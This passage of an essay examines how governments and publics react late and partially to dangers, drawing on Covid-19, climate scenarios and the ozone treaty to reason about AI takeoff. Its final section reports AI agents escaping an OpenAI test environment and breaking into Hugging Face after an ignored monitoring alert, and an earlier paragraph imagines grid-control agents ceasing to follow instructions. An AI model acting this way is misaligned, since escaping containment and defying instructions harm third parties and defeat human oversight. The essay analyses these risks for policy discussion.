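The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard oral evidence from 166 witnesses on how the UK's four governments made decisions, according to its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, sums up the response as "too little, too late". In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, she calls February 2020 "a lost month". All four governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus.

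The scientists who advise the UK government in emergencies first met about the virus on 22 January, as Hallett (2025) records in *Key themes, lessons and recommendations*. The prime minister first chaired the government's emergency committee forty days later, on 2 March, according to The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March, two months after the scientists' first meeting.

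It took fifty-one days to get from the first scientific meeting to a realistic view of the epidemic, and another ten to shut most of the country, with no plan for doing so. Most of the delay came before ministers grasped how bad the epidemic was. Testing was too limited to show how far the virus had spread, and the health department had assured everyone that the country was well prepared.

The Inquiry's best-known finding is that if the lockdown had come a week earlier, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, objected to the Inquiry's statement that modelling had "established" this figure, because the wording hid a good deal of uncertainty. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, who gave the modelling evidence,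 also told the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the effect of starting the whole response sooner. It doesn't show the effect of only replacing the week of voluntary measures with a lockdown. The regulator did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about timing.

It isn't surprising that a week should matter so much. If cases double every three days, then in seven days they multiply by

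2^(7/3) ≈ 5.

A government that imposes the same lockdown a week later starts with about five times as many infections. If the lockdown then shrinks the epidemic at the same rate, there are five times as many at every later stage. A delay of two weeks means about twenty-five times as many. The modelled reduction of 48% implies a smaller factor, about 1.9. This may be because people had already begun to avoid each other, which slowed the growth in cases, and because a lockdown does less to prevent infections inside hospitals and care homes. A forecaster who misses the date of the lockdown by one week but gets everything else right can therefore be wrong about deaths by a factor of two to five.

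The following autumn is even better evidence for Krakovna's argument. By September the governments could no longer blame ignorance, as they could in March, because they had better data, more testing and plenty of warning. The British government chose weak restrictions in England, and a second national lockdown followed on 5 November. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed to do more, but it waited until 23 October. Ministers in Northern Ireland extended their restrictions by a week, let them lapse for a week, and then brought them back for two. Only Scotland acted quickly, with strict local measures, and it avoided a national lockdown that autumn. All four governments then reacted late to the more transmissible Alpha variant because they pressed on with plans to relax the rules for Christmas. Hallett calls the repetition "inexcusable".

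### Forecasts that were too gloomy

Sammy Martin, who writes on the forum LessWrong, agreed that governments had been slow. He was more interested in what he and other pessimists had got wrong. In February 2020 he had described the outbreak as a rehearsal for an existential risk, at a time when the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 19% chance that the virus would spread to billions of people. A few months later Martin (2020), in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, went back over the early predictions and found that many had been too gloomy:

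- On 1 March Wei Dai, a well-known member of the same forum, predicted that 190 to 760 million people would die, with half the world infected. By the time Martin wrote, the forecasters at Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%.
- On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned people not to have high hopes of a government that copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Within two months New Zealand, Germany and others had suppressed the virus by copying some of them.
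- Behavioural scientists advising the British government were, in Martin's account, nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown. Compliance turned out to be higher than expected.
- Government modellers predicted that London would run out of intensive-care beds, and it didn't.

Martin also quotes Tara Kirk Sell, who studies pandemic preparedness. She said she had not had much faith that stay-at-home orders were even possible in the United States.

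Martin calls what these people had missed the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, a Latin phrase from a Terry Pratchett novel meaning "we who are about to die don't want to". The effect is that people and governments that planned badly for a danger react strongly once it is visible, though the reaction fades when the danger no longer seems close. When Schubert mentioned sleepwalk bias in a comment, Martin replied that it seemed to be the mirror image of his effect and that they had found the same thing independently. Martin's version is narrower because it predicts strong late reactions but not foresight.

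Some of the predictions are better evidence than others. Wei Dai's range implies that between 5 and 20% of infected people would die. This was conceivable if hospitals were overwhelmed, since early reports suggested that 10 to 20% would need hospital treatment. But if about 1% of infected people die, infecting half the world's population would cause roughly 39 million deaths, well below 80 million even if nobody reacted. Most of the error was therefore about how deadly the disease was. Martin saw the problem and replied that it doesn't affect predictions about what governments would do or how many people would catch the virus. Hanson's warning and the doubts about compliance are therefore better examples.

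The British doubts may have delayed the response. If ministers believed that the public would soon stop obeying a lockdown, they had a reason to save it for later. It is less clear who held this belief. Hallett found that several teams of behavioural advisers worked alongside each other, so nobody was properly accountable for the advice on "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions.

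Martin acknowledged that he noticed the effect only afterwards. He hinted in mid-March that things might go better than expected, but first said outright in April that the pessimists had been wrong. He also chose the predictions himself. An economist whom Schubert quotes in the comments thought that economists often make the opposite mistake, since many of their models assume that people take the future fully into account.

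### Why a model with fixed behaviour goes wrong

A simple epidemic model shows how an intelligent person could overlook the reaction. R is the average number of people each case infects, and R0 is its value at the start, when nobody is immune or taking precautions. In the standard model, people keep meeting at the same rate whatever happens, so R falls only because fewer people are left to infect. This example uses R0 = 3.

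1. When a fraction s of the population is still susceptible, each case infects 3s others on average.
2. Cases therefore rise until s is one third, by which time two thirds of the population have caught the virus.
3. Many people are still infectious at that point, so the virus goes on infecting others while it declines.
4. Let z be the fraction who ever catch it. Each of them exposes three people at random, so the average person has 3z exposures, and the chance of escaping all of them is e^(−3z). The fraction who escape is also 1 − z, which gives

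1 − z = e^(−3z).

The solution is z ≈ 0.94, so 94% of people catch the virus.

Now suppose that people read the news. Let D be the number of deaths a day, and let contacts fall to a fraction e^(−κD) of their normal level, where κ is larger the more strongly people respond. Then R = 3s × e^(−κD). While nearly everyone is still susceptible, R equals 1 when e^(−κD) is one third, which happens at

D = ln(3)/κ ≈ 1.1/κ.

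People relax when deaths fall below this level, which makes cases rise, and get scared when deaths go above it, which makes cases fall. The epidemic therefore settles near R = 1 even though hardly anyone is immune.

In a hypothetical region of ten million people, κ is 0.01, so each extra daily death cuts contacts by about 1%, and 1% of infected people die. Deaths level off at about 110 a day, which corresponds to 11,000 daily infections. They then decline slowly, because as people become immune, less fear is needed to keep R at 1. After a year about a third of the population has caught the virus and 33,000 people have died. If behaviour had stayed fixed, 94,000 would have died, most of them within a few months, even if hospitals had coped. The extra time is useful if someone develops a vaccine in it, and Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. Most people probably caught the virus eventually,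 but many of them had been vaccinated by then.

Martin describes the same mechanism as a control system. He noticed that R stayed close to 1 in countries without a coordinated response, such as the United States, which would be a strange coincidence if people were not adjusting to the news. Lockdowns had brought R to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Europe and to 0.4 in Wuhan. Five weeks after his post, R in the United States had reached 1 for the third time, as one would expect if people react to deaths, which lag infections by several weeks.

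Ceyhun Eksin, Keith Paarporn and Joshua Weitz had described the forecasting error in their 2019 paper *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*. They compared the standard model with one in which people reduce their contacts as cases mount. Outbreaks in the two models begin at almost the same speed but end with very different totals, so a forecaster can't tell from early case counts which model is right. They also simulated an outbreak in which people did change their behaviour, and repeatedly updated the standard model with data from it. Its forecasts remained poor because its equations left out people's reaction, and updating the model with new data didn't add it.

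Imperial College's Report 9, which Ferguson's group published on 16 March 2020, is the projection that most people remember. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, with 81% of both populations infected, in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". These numbers described a scenario that the group thought unlikely, not a forecast, so comparing the 510,000 with the actual death toll doesn't show that the model failed. The report probably also helped to bring about the lockdown a week later, which would make it a good example of a warning that people acted on.

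### How much people did without orders

Martin's effect covers both governments and private citizens. It matters which of them did more, but this is hard to tell because rising deaths frightened both at about the same time. If shops emptied in the week of a lockdown, the order might have kept customers away, or they might have stayed home anyway.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, separated the two by comparing businesses on either side of a legal border. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the border in Iowa, never had one. People on both sides work and shop in the same area and hear the same news, so a difference between them is probably due to the order. In other places, the order came earlier on one side than on the other. They used location data from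 about 45 million mobile phones to count customers at more than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries from early March to mid-May 2020.

Customer visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and legal orders account for only 7 points of that drop. A simpler analysis that compared counties with and without orders but ignored how frightened people were would have suggested that the orders cut visits by half.

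Several details support the view that fear caused most of the drop in visits. Visits were already falling before most of the orders began, and they fell more in counties with more COVID deaths. Customers avoided crowded shops more than quiet ones in the same industry. When places lifted their orders, visits rose by about 6.8%, close to the 7.4% drop when the orders began.

The phone data recorded visits, so the figures leave out online shopping and factories. A border comparison also misses any effect that crosses the border. If people in Iowa stayed at home partly because the governor of Illinois sounded alarmed, the study counts their caution as voluntary.

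This also doesn't mean that lockdowns were useless, as Syverson pointed out to Chicago Booth, his business school's magazine. People who decide for themselves how careful to be have little reason to consider the strangers they might infect. A small further cut in contacts can also matter a great deal when R is near 1. If voluntary caution holds R at 1, daily infections stay level. If an order then cuts the remaining contacts by a tenth, R falls to 0.9, and after ten rounds of infection (perhaps seven or eight weeks) daily infections are down to about 35% of their earlier level. Martin similarly argues that where frightened citizens have already brought R down to about 1, even a little foresight by the government makes a large difference.

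### How far the comparison with AI holds

Readers of Krakovna's post argued mainly about whether the pandemic was a good comparison for a slow takeoff. Barnett, who wrote his own post on the subject three years later, thought it was more like a fast one, since the virus went suddenly from affecting nobody to affecting everyone. In a slow takeoff, he argued, AI would already be doing a lot of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna partly agreed. She had first thought of the pandemic as a "medium" takeoff lasting some months, and she suggested that the response during 2020 was the better guide to a takeoff of that speed, and the lack of preparation in earlier years the better guide to a slow one. But she doubted that obvious economic effects would make people worry about more powerful systems, since some owners of household robots would say that theirs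 showed no sign of wanting to take over the world.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in his *Alignment Newsletter*, raised three further objections. First, he argued that COVID-19 had brought new problems, such as worldwide equipment shortages, whereas he expected the underlying causes of AI misbehaviour to stay much the same as systems improved. Another reader answered that governments had failed at problems they already understood, and Shah accepted that this weakened his point. Second, he noted that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be more than fast enough if they had several years to respond to AI. Third, he argued that people can hope to prevent a dangerous AI system from existing but cannot stop all new diseases from appearing. Krakovna replied that people can at least make new diseases rarer,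 through safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals.

The point about two months matters most, but the two months ended because hospitals were filling up. Shah himself thought AI would probably produce no single crisis to speed up decisions. If so, several years of slow takeoff could pass like the years before 2020, when experts warned of a coronavirus and most governments didn't stock up on masks.

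In the model with κ and D, the strong reaction depends on deaths that people can see while there is still time to act. Officials announced the number of COVID deaths every day, but AI may do its early damage in ways that nobody counts, or may do little damage until a late stage. If D is zero, e^(−κD) is 1 however large κ is, so even a very nervous public carries on as normal.

Feedback in the pandemic was also fast. A country that locked down saw deaths begin to fall within about a month, so people could tell whether they were doing enough and adjust. With AI, it could take years to find out whether a safety rule had worked. People who can't see the effects of their actions will find it harder to judge how much caution is right, and may stop too early.

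COVID-19 was also a familiar type of threat. Everybody has had an infectious disease, and Martin suspects that old instincts of disgust and memories of past epidemics made the reaction stronger. Governments also had laws ready. Hallett notes that the British government could act quickly by relying on existing public health legislation, although the resulting rules confused people and escaped much parliamentary scrutiny. A government that decides to shut down a dangerous AI system may first have to find out whether it has the legal power to do so.

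What worries me-too optimists least, and should probably worry them most, is self-protection.

Such optimists reason that because people reacted strongly to the virus, they will react strongly to AI too. But a reader of Martin's post objected that people may have reacted strongly only because isolating yourself was also the selfish thing to do. People who stayed at home protected themselves at once, whatever their neighbours did, whereas somebody who stops using an AI model isn't protected from a system that another company builds. In the American study, visits fell by 60 points, about 53 of them because of private decisions, and that part of the reaction has no close counterpart in AI. The rest was mostly the work of governments, and in Britain that part came late.

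AI development is easier to slow than the pandemic was in one respect, because a government has far fewer people to persuade or compel. Almost anybody could spread the virus, so hundreds of millions of people had to change their habits, while only a small number of companies can build the most advanced AI systems.

Even a strong reaction can be too weak for the danger. Martin points out that the measures of spring 2020 would have worked perfectly, despite the earlier sleepwalking, if R0 had been between 1.5 and 2, but would clearly have been inadequate if it had been 8. In the model, holding R at 1 means cutting contacts by a third when R0 is 1.5 and by seven eighths when it is 8. Another reader of his post thought that a late ban on AI would last several years at most, because researchers would find algorithms that achieve the same with less computing power. Similarly, each more transmissible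 variant of the virus made the existing restrictions less effective.

Wei Dai commented under Krakovna's post that he expected AI risk to become a party-political issue, and thought dangerous systems would easily find human allies who would obstruct any effective response. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later post that looks back on the whole pandemic, is calmer. It recommends expecting a middling response with partial solutions, since that is how crises usually go. A reader asked what use this advice was if a middling response to AI would still get everybody killed.

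Krakovna revisited her argument after the Omicron variant appeared and still endorsed it. She added that Britain had delayed its lockdown against Alpha so as not to "cancel Christmas", and that Canada and Britain had banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home. People had taken a long time to agree that masks mattered and that the virus was airborne. As far as she knew, the possibility of a laboratory leak had not led to any significant new effort to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

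She did see some improvement, since governments had generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus. This gave her some hope that smaller AI disasters could teach institutions to respond to warning signs, at least familiar ones. The Inquiry's findings give this hope limited support. When the Delta variant emerged in the spring of 2021, all four British governments delayed their plans to relax restrictions, which they had failed to do with Alpha. Yet they had no detailed plan for a variant that could escape the vaccines, and Hallett thinks Omicron would have been disastrous if it had been as severe as its predecessors. Britain needed about a year and three national lockdowns in England to learn this much about a single disease, and the lessons helped because each wave was so similar to the last.

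## Climate change: scenarios without policy and a slow, partial response

Governments have had decades to react to climate change, compared with weeks for COVID-19. Climate researchers have long worked with scenarios that deliberately leave out reactions, and seen readers mistake them for forecasts.

### What a no-policy scenario is for

A no-policy scenario is a projection that deliberately leaves out any policy aimed at the problem it describes. Suppose, in an invented example, a finance minister asks what a carbon tax would achieve. Her advisers calculate that the country would emit 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2040 without the tax and 45 million with it, so the tax would cut emissions by 15 million tonnes. If they had included in the first figure all the climate laws that worried voters might demand, they could have got 45 million in both cases and concluded that the tax was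 pointless. Leaving reactions out is the right method here, and it becomes sleepwalk bias only when somebody treats the 60 million as a forecast.

Climate researchers call such projections baselines. Some baselines omit only new efforts to limit climate change. Others omit every climate policy adopted since some earlier year, so they become less realistic with each new climate law.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

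The most famous baseline is RCP8.5, the highest of four Representative Concentration Pathways that researchers published in 2011 for use in climate models. The number means that by 2100 human influences add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface. In this scenario, people triple their carbon dioxide emissions and burn five times as much coal, turning some of it into vehicle fuel when the oil runs out. By the end of the century, the world is about 4.5°C warmer than before industrialisation.

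Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome, even without climate policy. Researchers chose it to represent the high end of the baseline scenarios, at around the 90th percentile. Some baselines, with different assumptions about society and technology, had total emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, the second lowest of the four pathways.

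Hausfather and his co-authors partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The choice of pathways also made the mistake easy, because RCP8.5 was the only one of the four that assumed no climate policy. A scientist who wanted to show what would happen if nobody acted had no other pathway to use. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) noted that both scientific and popular writers had widely described it as "business as usual". Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, an article about the dispute over this label, itself describes the pathway as meant to show policymakers a "business as usual" world.

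The label "business as usual" combines two claims: that governments adopt no climate policy, and that everything else develops as one would normally expect. RCP8.5 fits only the first. Somebody who read it as a forecast therefore made two mistakes. They showed sleepwalk bias by assuming that nobody would react, and they also picked one of the worst scenarios in which nobody does.

### The critics and the defenders

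In *Emissions*, a 2020 comment in Nature, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They argued that it had become less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. In 2019, Hausfather and Justin Ritchie had written that business as usual now meant about 3°C of warming. Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had asked in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters also feared that exaggerated projections would make the problem look hopeless, in which case an alarming prediction could help bring about the predicted outcome instead of preventing it.

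Other climate scientists disagreed about how much this mattered. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, did not object to dropping the term "business as usual" but did not think doing so achieved much. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, was harsher, and contrasted the 3°C with the 3 to 5°C that people usually cite from older projections.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 by comparing it with the world's actual carbon dioxide emissions. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's. The critics replied that two more moderate pathways came even closer. In any case, fifteen years is too short for the comparison to mean much, because the pathways have hardly separated by then. Early case counts in an epidemic are a weak test of projections for the same reason.

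A better defence of RCP8.5 is that emissions only partly determine warming. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, or how much of it forests and oceans will keep absorbing. In a scenario that continues current policies, the central estimate for 2100 is 2.8°C, but Hausfather and colleagues give a range from 2.1 to 3.7°C, with about a 2% chance of 4°C or more. An engineer designing a sea wall therefore has reason to study a very hot world even if governments act roughly as expected. Researchers can also use RCP8.5 to study how ice sheets behave at 4°C, regardless of which policies led to that warming, but neither use makes it a good forecast of what people will do.

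Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who describe the newest scenarios for climate models, largely accept the criticism. They call emissions as high as those of RCP8.5's successor "implausible", because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have been lower. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* presents seven scenarios, which researchers will use for the next assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

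Their new High scenario, which they say is neither "business as usual" nor a no-policy reference for the others, leads to roughly 3.3°C of warming by 2100. In it, governments repeal their climate policies, perhaps because people oppose wind farms near their homes or fear for jobs in coal and oil. So the highest scenario now includes a reaction, but one that increases warming. The commentator Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, thinks even this scenario is too high to be plausible. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* points out that uncertainty about the climate means the High scenario could still bring more than 4°C.

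In response to the change, President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He was treating a scenario as a prediction. Scientists who had presented RCP8.5 as the likely future had made the same mistake, which made his easier to make.

### Thirty-five years of reactions

If no reaction at all was the wrong forecast, a sufficient one would have been wrong too. The main warnings and treaties came in this order:

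- In 1979 a panel of the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C.
- In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun, and governments set up the IPCC, which published its first assessment in 1990.
- In 1992 governments signed a framework convention in Rio de Janeiro, which set a general aim but no binding cuts.
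- In 1997, in Kyoto, industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified the agreement.
- In 2015, in Paris, nearly every country agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it.

Annual greenhouse gas emissions have grown by more than half since the IPCC's first report in 1990. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly Emissions Gap Report, which compares what countries have promised with what is needed. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints much of the summary of the latest edition, from October 2026, puts 2025 emissions at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, give or take 5.5 billion. That was about the same as in 2024. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives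 average growth of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. These rates imply emissions of about 36 billion tonnes in 1990, while the IPCC's last full assessment put them at 38 billion.

Still, if emissions had kept growing at 1.7% a year after 2015, they would have reached about 64 billion tonnes in 2025, over 5 billion more than they did. The reaction to climate change explains at most that difference, assuming the old trend would otherwise have continued, because economies also grew more slowly for other reasons. The effort was also very uneven. Over the past decade 63 countries cut their emissions, by 1.8 billion tonnes in total, but 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

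The projections for 2100 depend on how much of what governments have promised one believes. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's figures:

| What governments do | Projected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C |
| Keep their pledges and then make similar efforts | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

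Promises have not become much more ambitious. Before the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, UNEP already thought that net-zero pledges could limit warming to 2.2°C, as The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) recalls. The gap between pledges and policies narrowed in the 2026 edition, but mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement.

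How partial the response is depends on the target, which has also moved. UNEP now thinks it is too late to avoid clearly exceeding 1.5°C of warming. The most ambitious path it still considers possible peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, and the pledges would deliver 11 to 15%, a quarter to a third of the cut. Staying below 2°C requires a 24% cut over the same period, and the pledges would deliver roughly half to three fifths of it.

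Delay has also made the task harder. The older plan, which would have kept warming within 0.1°C of the target, required cuts averaging 5.0% a year from 2019. The new one requires 5.7% a year from 2025, even though it allows more warming. People would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and nobody knows whether they can.

### Why the projections fell

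Warming reaches 4.5°C under RCP8.5 and 2.8°C under current policies. Hausfather and colleagues credit policy and technology together with only about 0.7°C of this 1.7°C difference, because they start from the average no-policy scenario in the IPCC's database, which leads to about 3.5°C. The other 1.0°C comes from RCP8.5 being an unusually high baseline, not from people reacting.

The 0.7°C is uncertain because nobody can observe the world in which governments did nothing. So far, the reaction has achieved the full 1.7°C if that world would have followed RCP8.5, but perhaps almost nothing if it would have followed one of the lowest baselines. The average is a reasonable choice between these extremes, though it may be slightly low, since some baselines in the database already include falls in the price of clean energy after 2011. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows governments'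 policies, gets a similar result with a different method. Its projection under existing policies fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

Projected warming can also fall partly because the calculation changes. UNEP's projection for current policies dropped from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that drop to updated methods.

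Policy and technology are much harder to separate from each other than from the baseline. Solar power shows why:

1. Bell Labs developed early solar cells in the 1950s.
2. The American government paid for research in the 1970s, when its main worry was oil.
3. Subsidies in Japan and Germany enlarged the market in the 1990s and 2000s, which helped manufacturers to cut their costs.
4. China then invested heavily in production for both its own market and export, and prices fell dramatically.

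Policy helped make solar panels cheap, and governments were involved at almost every step. But not all of that policy was a reaction to climate change. Governments also wanted energy security and an export industry, and without those motives the panels might have become cheap later. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's view that the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering the projections. Hausfather and his co-authors think the projections would probably have fallen without the agreement too, because clean energy was getting cheaper anyway.

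So people's reactions to climate change explain none of the first 1.0°C and much of the next 0.7°C, though nobody can say exactly how much. That supports Schubert's idea, but less strongly than a comparison with RCP8.5 suggests. Forecasters also made a mistake that his account doesn't quite cover. Since 2015, the world has installed solar and wind power faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. A forecaster who knew about every subsidy could still have underestimated the effect.

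### Why the ozone layer was different

Governments acted faster to protect the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, than they have on climate change. In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the layer disappeared over Antarctica every spring. In September 1987, 28 months later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

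That interval makes the reaction look faster than it was. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned about CFCs in 1974, the United States had banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer two months before the British report came out. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the 1974 warning, and the climate convention of 1992 came thirteen years after the 1979 report on carbon dioxide. One could choose other starting dates, but the climate negotiators were not obviously slower to produce a treaty, though theirs was much weaker.

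Even the Montreal Protocol was only a partial response at first. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which would not have saved the ozone layer. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for industrialised countries to 1996. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

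Four differences help to explain why governments could tighten this treaty so quickly.

A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could control the problem by regulating these companies. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from power stations, cars, farms and forests in every country.

DuPont had largely stopped looking for CFC substitutes around 1980 and started again in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. The Montreal Protocol then guaranteed a market for whatever the company found. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of the response to ozone depletion, as cheap solar panels were partly a result of the response to climate change. But chemists needed only a few years to develop CFC substitutes, while replacing coal, oil and gas means rebuilding much of the world economy.

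American officials estimated that the treaty's benefits to the United States, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be more than a hundred times the cost. They thought cutting CFCs would be worthwhile even if no other country did so. This left little reason to free-ride, whereas a country that cuts carbon dioxide emissions bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone.

The hole in the ozone layer was easy to picture, and satellites could show it growing. People were also already afraid of skin cancer. Warming is a slow change in averages, and it is harder to connect any one flood with it.

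The visibility of the ozone hole probably mattered less in 1987 than is usually assumed. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later wrote that the hole played no part in the formal talks because nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused it. That evidence came soon after the signing and helped governments agree on stricter limits in 1990. The low cost of the solution and the small number of producers may therefore explain more of the first agreement than the hole does, though the hole may have mattered more in the later ones.

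Like CFCs, advanced AI has few producers. But giving it up would be more like giving up fossil fuels, because a country or company that does so alone may lose a great deal and has no obvious substitute. A scenario writer who cites the Montreal Protocol to make a quick AI treaty plausible should explain who would bear the losses.

### How to write a partial, late reaction

Climate scenarios now include responses that are real but insufficient. In the Medium-to-Low scenario of Van Vuuren and colleagues, emissions follow current policies until 2040 and then decline gradually, with carbon dioxide reaching net zero around 2100. They explain this timing by saying that political obstacles weaken as people suffer more climate damage and clean technology gets cheaper. In High-to-Low, governments do little until the second half of the century and then cut emissions very fast.

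These reactions still come from outside the models, as they did in *The Limits to Growth*. Van Vuuren and his co-authors asked modelling teams to leave out the damage that warming does to farms, economies and ecosystems, because other researchers will calculate that damage from the results and would otherwise count it twice. In the story, damage changes people's minds, but the models include no damage that could trigger this change, so the writer has to choose when it happens.

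The choice also has to fit the rest of the scenario. For High-to-Low, the modellers used a background of fast economic growth, strong international institutions and rapid technological progress, so that governments can act late but forcefully. For High, they preferred a world of nationalism and regional conflict, in which a sudden burst of cooperation would be hard to believe.

A simple calculation shows why a writer needs both the size of a reaction and its date. Suppose that people emit the same amount every year for T years unless they react, and that after t years they cut emissions by a fraction f and keep them there. Total emissions then fall by

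f × (1 − t/T).

With T = 50, a 40% cut that begins in year 20 lowers the total by 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. The same cut in year 5 lowers it by 36%, and a 27% cut in year 5 has about the same effect as the 40% cut in year 20. "Governments eventually cracked down" could describe any of these. The formula suits carbon dioxide because warming depends mainly on total emissions. The date matters even more if the danger is a single event, such as an AI system escaping control, because a reaction the day after may achieve nothing.

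In the story about the blackout, the writer could add a law requiring a person to approve every switching operation. It comes into force in September 2030, eighteen months after the sixty deaths, in four of the eleven countries that bought the new model. When the agents stop following instructions in 2031, those four countries still have power. The writer then has to explain why the other seven lack the law. They may have thought the extra staff too expensive, or one of them may have adopted the law and repealed it after an election, as the United States joined the Paris Agreement, left it, rejoined and left again.

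## How governments, firms, publics and rival developers have reacted to AI

People have had much less time to react to AI than to climate change. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models famous, came out on 30 November 2022, so the record of their reactions covers about four years, and much of it dates from the second half of 2026.

Speeches and court orders are both reactions, so it helps to sort them into four kinds:

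- A statement commits nobody to anything.
- A voluntary measure changes what an actor does, but the actor can undo it at will.
- A binding rule is one that somebody must legally obey, whether or not anyone has made them.
- An enforced rule is a binding rule that an authority has used against somebody.

Governments, firms, publics and rival developers all reacted within nine months of ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but no leading developer paused. At the end of that month Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked the chatbot in Italy for four weeks. In July seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In August China's rules for public chatbots came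 into force.

Italy enforced its rule before the voluntary promises came because it could use an existing privacy law. Relying on that law also limited what Italy could achieve, since the authority was concerned with personal data and not with whether anyone could control the model.

### OpenAI after Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on difficult cybersecurity problems when hundreds of them got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) take these dates largely from OpenAI's own investigation:

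- In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents going online without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced it to the agents and decided that the evaluation could continue.
- The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.
- On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

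Detection came twelve days after the main attack began and 23 days after the alert in June. The alert resembles the fire drill that Grace described, in which the alarm rings and people stay in the room. Hugging Face did better, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

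OpenAI acted quickly after the discovery. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company says it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after the discovery.

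The public learned of the two-week pause only on 18 August, 29 days after the discovery. Anyone relying on press releases would therefore date OpenAI's decision about a month too late. Governments often act through officials before ministers announce anything, so it is easy to make the same mistake with them.

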